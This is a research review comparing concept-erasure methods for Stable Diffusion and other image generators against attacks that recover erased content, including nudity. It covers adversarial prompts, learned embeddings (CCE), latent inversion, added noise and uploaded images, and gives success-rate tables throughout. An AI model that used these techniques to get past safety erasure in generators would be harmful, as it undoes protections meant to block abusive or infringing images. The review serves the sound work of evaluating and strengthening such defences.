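Critics of concept erasure argue that rewritten prompts brought churches back because an eraser trained on text cuts the links between certain inputs and an image but leaves the denoiser able to generate it. Any input that avoids the severed links will restore the concept. On this view, adversarial training severs more links, so the model looks safer in tests that use prompts, but it can still generate what it could before.

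Pham and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2023, when they concluded that erasers were probably just filtering inputs. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) warned that this filtering can give "a false sense of security". In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to robust erasers, objecting that RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO "still build robustness around prompts or embeddings associated with the erased concept". *TINA+* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, says that cutting text-image links leaves the "visual knowledge" in place.

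"Visual knowledge" is a vague term, and it's hard to test whether a model has it. Lu and colleagues offer a distinction that is easier to test.

### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

Let $x$ be a picture and $c$ the name of a concept. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model draws $x$ when someone asks for $c$ has two factors:

$$p(x\,|\,c)\;\propto\;p(x)\;p(c\,|\,x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the picture's unconditional likelihood, or how likely the model is to generate it with no prompt. The factor $p(c\,|\,x)$ is how strongly the model associates the picture with the name. An eraser can make Van Gogh pictures rare by lowering either factor.

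Lu and colleagues distinguish roughly two kinds of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers generation and can leave the concept's unconditional likelihood mostly unchanged. Destruction-based removal lowers that likelihood. The denoiser's unprompted prediction corresponds to $p(x)$, and the difference between its prompted and unprompted predictions corresponds to $p(c\,|\,x)$. ESD's formula reverses that difference, so in theory ESD is a clear case of avoidance. But the same weights produce both predictions, so an edit aimed at one will usually disturb the other.

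If an eraser only teaches a model to avoid churches, the model should still be able to finish a half-drawn church, because the drawing supplies the information that the prompt can't. If the eraser removes churches from the model, the model should fail at this task. The two models should also draw different things when asked for a church. After removal, the name still steers the denoiser towards where churches used to be, so the model should draw something similar to a church, whereas a model trained to avoid churches is steered away from them and could draw almost anything.

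Lu and colleagues tested this last prediction by prompting models with the erased concept's name at successive stages of erasure. With two methods that target the concept directly, the pictures gradually changed to show a neighbouring concept. With ESD, the pictures changed more abruptly, varied more, and looked more like those the model generates without a prompt.

### Seven erasers under the same probes

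Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painters' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Two are the variants of ESD. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the cross-attention matrices with a formula. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on pictures of the concept, so the denoiser gets worse at them. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, in this case 1.75 times as far. The only robust erasers are RECE and STEREO. STEREO uses an inner attack to learn embeddings that bring the concept back, then erases the concept for those embeddings as well.

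The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier's top answer was the erased object. It leaves out the styles, which Lu and colleagues scored only with CLIP. It includes UCE for comparison because RECE makes the same kind of edit and adds an inner attack. The last row gives the accuracy for concepts that nobody tried to erase, where higher is better.

| Test | UCE | RECE | STEREO |
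|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Textual inversion (a learned embedding) | 71.2 | 58.2 | 6.3 |
| Completion after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Completion after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 68.2 | 63.8 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.7 | 52.8 |

RECE's results fit the critics' account well. Compared with UCE, it cut the success of UnlearnDiffAtk by almost three quarters, but that of textual inversion by less than a fifth and that of completion after ten steps by about a quarter. RECE's inner attack therefore helped against all three, but far less against the two that don't work through prompts.

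Textual inversion is one of RECE's worst results, even though RECE's inner attack also solves for embeddings. This is awkward for the critics, because if erasers blocked the routes they were trained on, textual inversion should be among RECE's best results. Training on a route evidently doesn't guarantee protection there. RECE's attack accounts only for what the cross-attention matrices do to an embedding, while textual inversion optimises a vector against the whole denoiser.

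STEREO looks much more like removal. It almost always resisted the learned embeddings, and its weakest result, apart from inpainting, came from pictures that the original model had started. That result rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent when the original model ran the first ten steps instead of the first five, with nothing else changed. Ten steps fix more of the layout, so some of the extra churches and parachutes probably came from the original model. It can't account for all of them, because the same ten steps gave only 3.2 percent when a model erased by gradient ascent finished the picture.

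STEREO and gradient ascent had the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts, at 52.8 and 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE. In the examples that Lu and colleagues show, erasing Van Gogh with either method also damaged images of churches and Picassos. Some of STEREO's apparent robustness may therefore come from general damage to the model.

The inpainting row is weak evidence about erasure, because the missing box covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier apparently scored the whole picture, including the part the model did not fill in. Lu and colleagues' CLIP scores for this probe cover only the filled-in area. There the original model scored 29.5, RECE 26.3 and STEREO 22.7. For comparison, gradient ascent scored 24.3 on ordinary prompts, where the classifier detected the object in only 0.6 percent of pictures. STEREO may therefore have filled in very little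 of the concept, despite its 63.8 percent in the table.

The measured gap between prompts and the other routes may also be too wide, because this study's prompt attack was rather weak. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 17 to 21 percent of the time against the two ESD variants, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 26 to 60 percent against ESD for four objects. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same attack recovered churches from RECE 54 percent of the time. The studies used different objects and settings, and Lu and colleagues' averages include objects, such as cassette players, that classifiers often miss, but RECE's 7.2 percent is still not a reliable estimate of its resistance to prompts.

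### Searching by adding noise

The noise probe supplies no picture, so it is a good test of whether the concept is still in the model. If a model avoids churches because the prompt steers it away from them, random noise might cause it to generate one again.

For each prompt, Lu and colleagues tried 24 noise settings and let CLIP pick the picture closest to the erased concept, which gave the model many more chances than an ordinary prompt does. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the probe that allowed one picture per prompt. It succeeded 4 percent of the time across their concepts, and 9 percent for objects. Most of their concepts and three of their six erasers were different from Lu and colleagues', but the number of attempts probably accounts for some of the difference in success rates.

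Some of the effect also occurs without extra noise. Stable Diffusion users often choose samplers that add a standard amount of noise at each step. With one such sampler, the classifier found the erased concept in 16.9 percent of UCE's pictures and 20.4 percent of ESD-x's. The probe raised these rates to 21.9 and 30.7 percent. So a user might partly undo an erasure by changing an ordinary setting, at least for erasers without an inner attack.

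Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. I don't think this adds much to the experiments. The proof assumes the model retains some trace of the concept, which is what the probe is meant to test, and a probability above zero can be far too small to matter.

Lu and colleagues added a more directed search in the final version of their paper. They trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then used its gradient at each step to push the latent towards the concept. A third-party summary of that version gives success rates of 33.3 percent against RECE and 5.8 percent against STEREO, rising to 36.7 and 20.3 percent when noise was also added. STEREO resisted the classifier and the noise separately, but was less resistant to the two combined. However, the classifier has itself learned what the concept looks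 like, so it may contribute some of what appears in the picture.

### Text, embeddings and latents in M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues reach the critics' conclusion after testing another robust eraser, Receler. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried to restore each category with text, learned embeddings and inverted latents, using 150 test cases per category for ordinary prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased object. With ordinary prompts, the detector found the object in 96.1 percent of the unerased model's pictures.

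| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
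| Latent inverted on the original model, prompt naming the object | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler's adversarial training clearly helped against text and helped substantially against embeddings learned on the original model. Such an embedding did no better against Receler than the object's name. When Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the example pictures before learning these embeddings, ESD's rate rose to 74.0 percent but Receler's rose only to 15.1 percent. Embeddings learned on Receler itself worked much better, with results ranging from 18 percent for birds to 92 percent for dogs.

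Receler's advantage disappears when the attacker uses inverted latents and an empty prompt. It did no better than the other erasers when the attacker inverted the picture on the erased model, and it did worse than plain ESD when the attacker used the original model. Adding the object's name to the prompt lowered Receler's rate from 79.0 to 28.0 percent. This drop is consistent with the text triggering the protection, since naming the object should make an unprotected model more likely to draw it.

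With an empty prompt, UCE scored almost the same whether the attacker inverted the picture on the erased model or on the original, and the rates for individual objects nearly match too. UCE edits only the matrices that process the text, so the two models are probably almost identical when the prompt is empty. The critics are right about UCE in that case. But a nearly unchanged model will also redraw nearly any picture whose latent it receives, so high rates are expected in this test.

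Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses attention maps to find the region of the latent associated with the concept and replaces that region with random noise. This lowered Receler's worst result from 94.4 to 42.2 percent. IRECE can protect a hosted service, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who has the code could leave it out.

### Training the model with an empty prompt

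If the critics are right, an eraser should become more robust when it also changes what the denoiser does without a prompt. Xiang and colleagues tested this with VisualErase, which uses pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh, one picture has his style and the other is a realistic version with the same content and layout. Call their latents $z$ and $z'$. The researchers mix noise $\epsilon$ into the first latent, giving $z_t=a_t z+s_t\epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $s_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. They then train the denoiser to predict

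$$\frac{z_t-a_t z'}{s_t}\;=\;\epsilon+\frac{a_t}{s_t}\,(z-z')$$

This target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. When the denoiser predicts this target, its prediction includes the Van Gogh style as part of the noise, so removing the predicted noise leaves the realistic version. VisualErase trains the denoiser on this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. A further loss term keeps the denoiser's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

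Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with earlier erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Van Gogh's style. The TINA+ attack searches for starting noise that makes the model redraw a given picture without a text prompt.

| Eraser | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
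| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AdvUnlearn's row probably illustrates the critics' case most clearly. The prompt attack almost never worked, but the embedding attack recovered the style about three quarters as often as on the unerased model, and TINA+ did almost as well as on the unerased model. AdvUnlearn didn't edit the denoiser, so it isn't surprising that an attack that uses no text gets past it.

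An ablation also supports the critics' explanation. When Xiang and colleagues trained VisualErase only with the pictures' prompts, TINA+ still succeeded 66 percent of the time. Training only with the empty prompt cut that to 2 percent. The pictures and the target were the same in both cases, so the drop came almost entirely from training with the empty prompt.

Whether VisualErase removed the style more generally is less clear. It trains on noisy versions of Van Gogh pictures with an empty prompt, which are much like the latents that TINA+ passes through, so its success against TINA+ could be another case of an eraser blocking a route it trained on. Its results against the other six attacks are more impressive, because those attacks used adversarial prompts or embeddings, which it never trained on, and none recovered the style. However, none of the seven attacks changed the weights.

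### The dispute over which attacker matters

A defender could accept all these results and still argue that most don't matter for a hosted service where users can only type prompts. The denoiser's remaining ability to draw a church would be harmless there as long as no prompt could make it draw one. Weng and colleagues themselves call white-box access "rarely realistic".

This also makes it sensible to edit only the text encoder. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) train only the first block of the CLIP encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged. They present this as an advantage because the edited encoder works with several generators, including the newer Flux, without more training. On the critics' view, this design leaves the concept entirely intact.

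The defenders' reply is reasonable, but it covers fewer services than it might seem to, because many let users upload and edit pictures. *ACE* (2025) gives the example of a user uploading a picture of Pikachu and asking the model to add sunglasses. The request doesn't mention Pikachu, so an eraser that depends on the text has no effect. Services that accept only text aren't safe by default either, as BEAP's results against Receler showed.

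When a model's weights are published, attackers can use any route. Editing the text encoder then offers almost no protection, because a user can put the original encoder back. But the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also public, so anyone who wants a concept that was erased from it can download the original model. Robustness with open weights therefore matters mainly for models whose makers publish only the erased version.

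In that situation, some of the probes are no longer practical attacks. Lu and colleagues' completion test needs the original model to start the picture, and an attacker who had that model would have no reason to use the erased one. The test can still help show what an eraser did. Textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk remain practical because they need only the erased weights and some pictures. A related public model can sometimes replace the missing original. Weng and colleagues inverted pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, gave the latents to Receler's version of 1.4 with an empty prompt, and recovered the objects 90.5 percent of the time.

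### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree on nearly all these numbers and still disagree about whether robust erasure works. One dispute is whether training against attacks on continuous vectors also protects against embedding attacks. Defenders expect it to, and STEREO's low attack success rates suggest that it can, but the results for RECE, AdvUnlearn and Receler show that it often doesn't. This dispute seems to me the easiest to settle, because an embedding attack gives the model no picture to copy during generation, and researchers can run the same attack on every eraser.

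Attacks that supply a picture or a latent are harder to interpret. If such an attack gets a church out of a model that had churches erased, critics take this as evidence that the model can still generate one. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) strengthens their case by finding that the starting noise behind such pictures is no less likely than ordinary noise. Defenders can answer that the attacker supplied the church and the model only decoded it.

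Shi and colleagues found the same problem inside the denoiser. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after erasure. They then added the original responses back while the erased model was generating. In their main comparison, this restored objects 68 percent of the time on average and styles 24 percent, while using random features almost never restored the concept.

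However, the added signal could also produce the concept when the prompt didn't ask for it, so Shi and colleagues leave open whether the erased model had kept the concept or built it from that signal. Their follow-up results were also much weaker. When they fixed the intervention in advance, it restored cats to a UCE model in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, it restored a dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures, only slightly more than the 8 for random features.

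The sides also disagree about whether changes to the weights should count. Pham and colleagues excluded them as trivial, but *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses them to test whether erasure is reversible, and keeps them small for that reason. I think the answer depends on the amount of training. If a concept comes back after far less training than a model needs to learn it from scratch, the erased model probably kept much of it.

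The two sides also disagree about why robust erasers score so well against prompts. Defenders say the inner attack provides real protection, at least in the region it searched. Critics suspect that it often misleads the attacker's search or damages the model generally. General damage can't easily explain all of STEREO's results. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 30 percent lower than UCE's, and a loss of that size would have cut textual inversion's success rate from 71 percent to about 50. The actual success rate was 6 percent, so either STEREO did something specific to the erased concept or the embedding search failed for some other reason.

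## Learned embeddings: the test that separated the robust erasers

The best robust erasers perform almost equally well against prompt attacks, but not against attacks that use learned embeddings. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested nudity erasure with CCE, the concept-inversion attack. CCE succeeded 46 to 83 percent of the time against RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn, but only 4 percent of the time against the paper's own method, also called STEREO. Part of that method's advantage comes from facing a familiar attack, because it trains against inversion.

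### Why a free vector is harder to resist than a prompt

Pham and colleagues ran CCE with 6 example images for a style and 30 for an object. The attack searches for the vector $v$ that should stand for a new token:

$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent of an example image, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, and $c_v$ is a short prompt containing the new token. If the vector helps the erased model predict the noise in pictures of a tench, it functions as a word for tench.

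*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) notes that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the same error as CCE. However, UnlearnDiffAtk must produce real tokens. For each position in its prefix, it keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses the most probable one. After each step, it adjusts the values so that they are valid probabilities again. CCE has no such constraint and uses whatever vector the optimisation produces.

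CCE also has advantages unrelated to real tokens. It learns from many pictures instead of one, and it ran for 1,000 steps in the original experiments, while Srivatsan and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk for 40. But CCE learns a single vector and uses it in every prompt, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each prompt and can choose three to five tokens. Each attack can try things the other can't, so a model could resist CCE and still fail against prompts.

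### Four robust erasers under three attacks

Srivatsan and colleagues used 95 test prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For CCE, they put the same learned vector in front of every prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent and FID for image quality.

| Eraser | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 14.13 |
| ESD | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 14.49 |
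| RACE | 30.68 | 11.57 | 83.15 | 20.28 |
| RECE | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 | 14.90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 15.84 |
| STEREO | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 |

On the two prompt attacks alone, AdvUnlearn would rank slightly ahead of STEREO. RACE's adversarial training cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate by two thirds compared with ESD, but it lowered CCE's by only three percentage points. RECE did worst of the four against UnlearnDiffAtk but second best against CCE, which makes some sense because it solves for embeddings.

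The same researchers also erased Van Gogh's style and the tench. This table includes Ablating Concepts, an ordinary eraser that trains the model to treat a concept as a more general one, for example Grumpy Cat as a cat.

| Eraser | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: CCE | Tench: UnlearnDiffAtk | Tench: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 68.0 | 100 | 97.2 |
| ESD | 36 | 28.0 | 40 | 98.8 |
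| Ablating Concepts | 30 | 56.8 | 2 | 95.8 |
| RECE | 64 | 55.2 | 28 | 93.6 |
| RACE | 2 | 95.6 | 14 | 92.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 51.8 | 2 | 91.0 |
| STEREO | 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 9.8 |

For the tench, the inner attacks of RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn gave almost no protection against CCE. Ablating Concepts has no inner attack, but it resisted UnlearnDiffAtk as well as AdvUnlearn did.

RACE starts from an ESD model, but in the Van Gogh tests CCE succeeded against it far more often than against ESD, and more often than against the unerased model. Chance may partly explain this, because all 500 pictures in each of these CCE tests depend on one learned vector, so a lucky or unlucky search affects every picture. STEREO's 17 percent is also less impressive given that CCE succeeded only 68 percent of the time against the unerased model, so the attack still worked a quarter as often as it did with no erasure.

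### How far to trust the CCE scores

Zhang and colleagues ran CCE against AdvUnlearn themselves and got much lower rates: 39.44 percent for nudity, 28 for Van Gogh, 36 for churches, 48 for parachutes, 24 for the tench and 44 for garbage trucks. Srivatsan and colleagues found 91 percent for the tench, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 24. Four groups have now measured CCE against AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh, getting 28, 44, 52 and 83 percent.

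The prompts probably explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues inserted the learned vector into their existing test prompts, where the other words can steer the picture away from the erased concept. Srivatsan and colleagues used only "A photo of a" followed by the vector. The training pictures may also have differed. But even in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, CCE succeeded much more often than UnlearnDiffAtk. It is well established that AdvUnlearn is weak against learned embeddings, but not how weak it is.

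Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation for CCE's success besides the larger search space: inversion is designed to learn new concepts, so it can represent objects that the model never saw in training. If that were the main reason, CCE would be a poor test of whether an eraser had worked.

Pham and colleagues have evidence against this. Besides their missing-digit experiment, they tried inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it worked significantly worse for concepts the training data probably lacked than for well-represented ones. They also took embeddings learned on erased models and used them in the original model, which then generated the erased concept. If inversion had assembled Van Gogh's style from unrelated features of the erased model, there would be little reason to expect the original model to produce his style from the same vector.

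This transfer does not always happen. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for celebrities erased with a partial version of their own method, the learned vectors worked only on the erased model. They suspect that inversion had reconstructed the person from related concepts that remained in the model. Testing a learned vector on the original model is therefore an easy and useful way to check what a successful inversion means.

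### How STEREO finds embeddings and then starts again

Pham and colleagues had already suggested adversarial training as a possible remedy for CCE. STEREO trains adversarially, but only to find dangerous embeddings, and then discards the resulting model.

The first stage, called Search Thoroughly Enough, alternates between two steps:

1. Fine-tune the denoiser for 200 steps to steer it away from the concept, much as ESD does.
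2. Freeze the denoiser and run inversion for 3,000 steps, using pictures of the concept that the original model generated. This produces a vector that brings the concept back.

The next round erases the concept for that vector too, so a new inversion has to find a different vector. Srivatsan and colleagues keep two learned vectors.

The second stage, Robustly Erase Once, returns to the original weights $\theta^*$ and fine-tunes them for another 200 steps. Write $\Delta(p)=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)$ for what a prompt $p$ contributes to the original model's prediction. Leaving out a rescaling of these terms, the training target at the default settings is

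$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\Delta(a)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(p_i)$$

where each $p_i$ is a prompt containing one of the $K$ learned vectors, and $a$ is an anchor prompt. The anchor places the concept in a setting, such as a parachute in the sky. Adding "parachute in the sky" and subtracting "parachute" leaves roughly the sky. The denoiser learns to produce this target when prompted with either the concept's name or one of the learned vectors. GPT-4 wrote 200 anchors for each concept, and training picks one at random each time.

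The original model computes every $\Delta(p_i)$, so the method assumes that vectors found on erased models have the same meaning in the original. The transfer that Pham and colleagues observed suggests they usually do.

Srivatsan and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed or replaced, again on nudity. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
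| First stage only | 0.00 | 54.73 | 50.32 |
| Learned vectors with ESD's target | 0.00 | 35.78 | 38.06 |
| Learned vectors with the target from Ablating Concepts | 10.52 | 86.31 | 19.85 |
| STEREO's target, no learned vectors | 4.21 | 46.31 | 11.58 |
| STEREO's target, one learned vector | 2.46 | 8.42 | 13.09 |
| STEREO's target, two learned vectors, one anchor | 1.05 | 41.05 | 17.28 |
| Full method | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 |

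The first row is ordinary adversarial training against inversion. It ruined the images, and CCE still succeeded more than half the time, so training on an attack wasn't enough to stop it. With STEREO's target but without the learned vectors, CCE succeeded 46 percent of the time. The low score required both the target and the learned vectors, along with many anchors. CCE's success rate fell from 32.63 percent with five anchors to 17.89 percent with a hundred and 4.21 percent with two hundred.

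Extra anchors help, which is a little surprising because AdvUnlearn's retained prompts serve a similar purpose and made that model easier to attack. Srivatsan and colleagues think varied backgrounds let the training separate the concept from its surroundings more precisely. The anchors also differ from the retained prompts because they name the concept, and the training target then subtracts the concept's contribution.

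### Whether protection carried over from embeddings to prompts

CCE uses the same route, objective and search method as STEREO's inner attack. The test is still informative because CCE uses different example images and learns a new vector on the finished model, so STEREO can't have passed by memorising two vectors. But its 4 percent score is against the kind of attack it was built to withstand.

STEREO trained on inversion, so the prompt attacks are the ones it had not seen. UnlearnDiffAtk has the same objective as inversion but searches real tokens, while Ring-A-Bell also searches real tokens but has a different objective. STEREO resisted both almost as well as AdvUnlearn for nudity, and it resisted UnlearnDiffAtk slightly better than AdvUnlearn did for Van Gogh and the tench. Protection therefore appears to have carried over from inversion to prompt attacks but not the other way, since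 AdvUnlearn withstood the prompt attacks but failed against inversion.

However, Ring-A-Bell succeeded only 4.21 percent of the time against the version of STEREO trained without learned vectors. Nearly all of STEREO's resistance to this attack therefore came from the anchor-based target, not from protection that carried over from learned embeddings. There is no matching result for UnlearnDiffAtk, where the learned vectors may have mattered more.

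The other erasers' inner attacks also search continuous vectors, but AdvUnlearn's short searches change only a prefix and RACE's stay close to the concept's name. STEREO runs two searches of 3,000 steps each and doesn't restrict the vector. Its total of 6,000 steps is far below AdvUnlearn's 30,000, so a few long, unrestricted searches may work better than many short ones. STEREO's training takes 42 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 113 for RACE and 147 for a faster variant of AdvUnlearn.

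### How many embeddings it takes to cover a concept

Nguyen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between learned vectors to investigate how many must be erased if one is not enough. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

They ran inversion on the unerased model for five concepts and kept the vectors from steps 300 to 500, all of which produced the concept. Erasing one of these vectors with Ablating Concepts also disabled the others, whose similarity to it was at least 0.6. Running inversion again on the erased model found a new vector that brought the concept back, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones. Erasure had apparently disabled the vectors near the erased one, but more distant vectors could still produce the concept.

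Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a concept occupies a subspace, the set of all combinations of several vectors. They repeated the cycle of erasure and inversion, then checked how closely later vectors matched the subspace formed by the earlier ones. With three vectors, the similarity passed 0.6. It would be about 0.06 for random vectors of 768 numbers, so the later vectors were largely combinations of the first three.

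CCE succeeded 85.32 percent of the time when STEREO's second stage was applied to two learned vectors, but 3.21 percent of the time when it was applied to three. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.52 percent of the time against the three-vector version.

The figure of three vectors is unlikely to hold in general. Srivatsan and colleagues used two learned vectors and got low rates for nudity and the tench. Nguyen and colleagues found their vectors with a different eraser and tested different concepts, and either difference could change how much of the subspace two vectors cover. They also found a single vector close to all three, and erasing it disabled all three. A new inversion still recovered the concept, so disabling the known vectors does not prove that the rest of the subspace is safe.

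Their own eraser, SuMa, tries to remove the subspace with less damage to other images. It uses the fact that inversion passes through more general concepts on its way to a specific one: after 50 steps, a vector for Grumpy Cat means something more like "cat". SuMa collects these early vectors as a reference and the final vectors as the target. It then trains the cross-attention matrices $W_i$ to reduce

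$$\sum_{i,j}\big\|W_i u_j-P_iW_i u_j\big\|^2$$

where $u_j$ is the encoded prompt for the $j$th target vector and $P_i$ projects onto the reference subspace in layer $i$. The loss is zero when every target lands inside the reference subspace, so the model treats Grumpy Cat as a cat. One further term keeps the reference vectors where they are, and another is the loss from Ablating Concepts.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects are a dog breed, a garbage truck and a golf ball, and the characters are Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2-D2. Results on version 1.5 were very similar.

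| Eraser | Objects: CCE | Objects: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: CCE | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Characters: CCE | Characters: UnlearnDiffAtk | FID, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 74 | 86 | 82 | 97 | 94 | 17.04 |
| RACE | 74 | 17 | 82 | 6 | 95 | 6 | 26.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76 | 18 | 83 | 3 | 95 | 3 | 18.47 |
| STEREO | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 27.33 |
| SuMa | 12 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 17 | 19 | 18.33 |

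These tests independently confirm STEREO's robustness, but not its image quality. Srivatsan and colleagues reported an FID of 16.49 after erasing the tench, about two points worse than the unerased model. In these tests, the gap is ten points. Nguyen and colleagues re-implemented STEREO, so their settings may partly explain the larger gap, but Lu and colleagues also found that STEREO damaged unrelated concepts.

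SuMa trades some robustness for much better images. It also trains on inversion, so UnlearnDiffAtk is its unseen attack, and the two attacks succeed at similar rates. Its robustness is sensitive to the choice of reference vectors. When they came from step 70 instead of step 50, CCE's success rate rose from 12 to 56 percent for objects and from 17 to 83 percent for characters. SuMa also doesn't suit nudity, because inversion reaches that concept within its first few steps, without passing through a general concept that SuMa could use.

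### Resisting inversion without an inner attack

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an eraser that uses no adversarial training but resists CCE better than most robust erasers. It trains selected layers to respond to the concept's prompt as they would to a harmless one, while protecting their behaviour on other inputs.

BARRIER records a layer's activations for the concept and finds the directions in which they vary most. Along each direction, it marks the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, where training can change the layer freely. It then computes and penalises the largest change that an update could cause anywhere in the neighbouring ranges. The resulting mathematical guarantee covers only the content to be preserved, and Miksa and colleagues state that it does not ensure that the concept is gone.

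On STEREO's nudity test, Miksa and colleagues report attack success rates against BARRIER of 13.68 percent for CCE, 16.84 for Ring-A-Bell and 37.89 for UnlearnDiffAtk, with an FID of 16.61. AdvUnlearn shows the opposite pattern. They describe the CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk figures as the lowest among erasers without adversarial training, but their comparison omits Ablating Concepts, which Srivatsan and colleagues measured at a lower 25.80 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk. The CCE result still stands out. Miksa and colleagues also applied BARRIER to the newer Flux.1 [dev], where it reduced nudity detections on ordinary test prompts from 605 to 171 but raised FID from 21.32 to 31.11.

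UnlearnDiffAtk found prompts that recover the concept from BARRIER, but CCE did not find an equally effective vector, perhaps because a single vector had to work for all 95 prompts. CCE is therefore not always the hardest test of the text input. A low CCE score, including STEREO's, shows only that one particular search had little success. An attacker who learned several vectors, or a separate one for each prompt, might do better.

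Attackers can also adapt the objective to the defence. Pham and colleagues found that ordinary inversion failed against Negative Prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the guidance formula to steer generation away from the concept. They then rewrote the inversion loss to match the altered formula. With this attack, a classifier recognised the erased objects in 76.2 percent of pictures on average, compared with 28.6 percent without an attack. The CCE results for STEREO come from the standard loss, so a loss adapted to STEREO might also do better.

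### Later tests of STEREO

Later inversion tests have mostly supported STEREO, with attacks succeeding at most about 6 percent of the time in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Xiang and colleagues. Inversion came closest to breaking STEREO with its 85 percent success rate against the version with two learned vectors, which shows how much the method depends on finding enough of them.

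Other attacks have succeeded more often. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports success rates for five attacks on STEREO, not including CCE, averaged over six concepts with 80 prompts each. Ring-A-Bell and P4D each succeeded only 2.92 percent of the time, but UnlearnDiffAtk reached 24.84 percent, well above the 0 to 4 percent in STEREO's original tests. The most successful attack, at 59.58 percent, optimised the starting noise and left the prompt unchanged.

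## Image inputs: attacks that add a picture to the prompt

Prompts and learned embeddings both reach the denoiser as text vectors, but many generators, including Stable Diffusion, also let a user upload a picture with the prompt, for example to turn a rough sketch into a finished painting. The sampler mixes noise into the picture's latent $z$ and starts generation from the result, $z_t$, instead of pure noise, while the prompt steers the denoiser as usual. The output stays close to the upload if the sampler adds little noise, but a lot of noise leaves only the layout and main colours, and the prompt decides most of the rest. This process redraws the whole picture, whereas inpainting keeps part of the upload unchanged.

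Training only on text rarely exposes an eraser to latents that already contain part of the concept. ESD's training latents come from the partly edited model, so they presumably contain less and less of the concept as erasure proceeds, and the denoiser gets little training in steering away from a partly formed church. RACE and STEREO use pictures of the concept in their inner attacks, but only to find a better text vector. The standard version of AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unedited, so it processes an uploaded picture of a church exactly as the original model did, apart from any difference in the text vectors.

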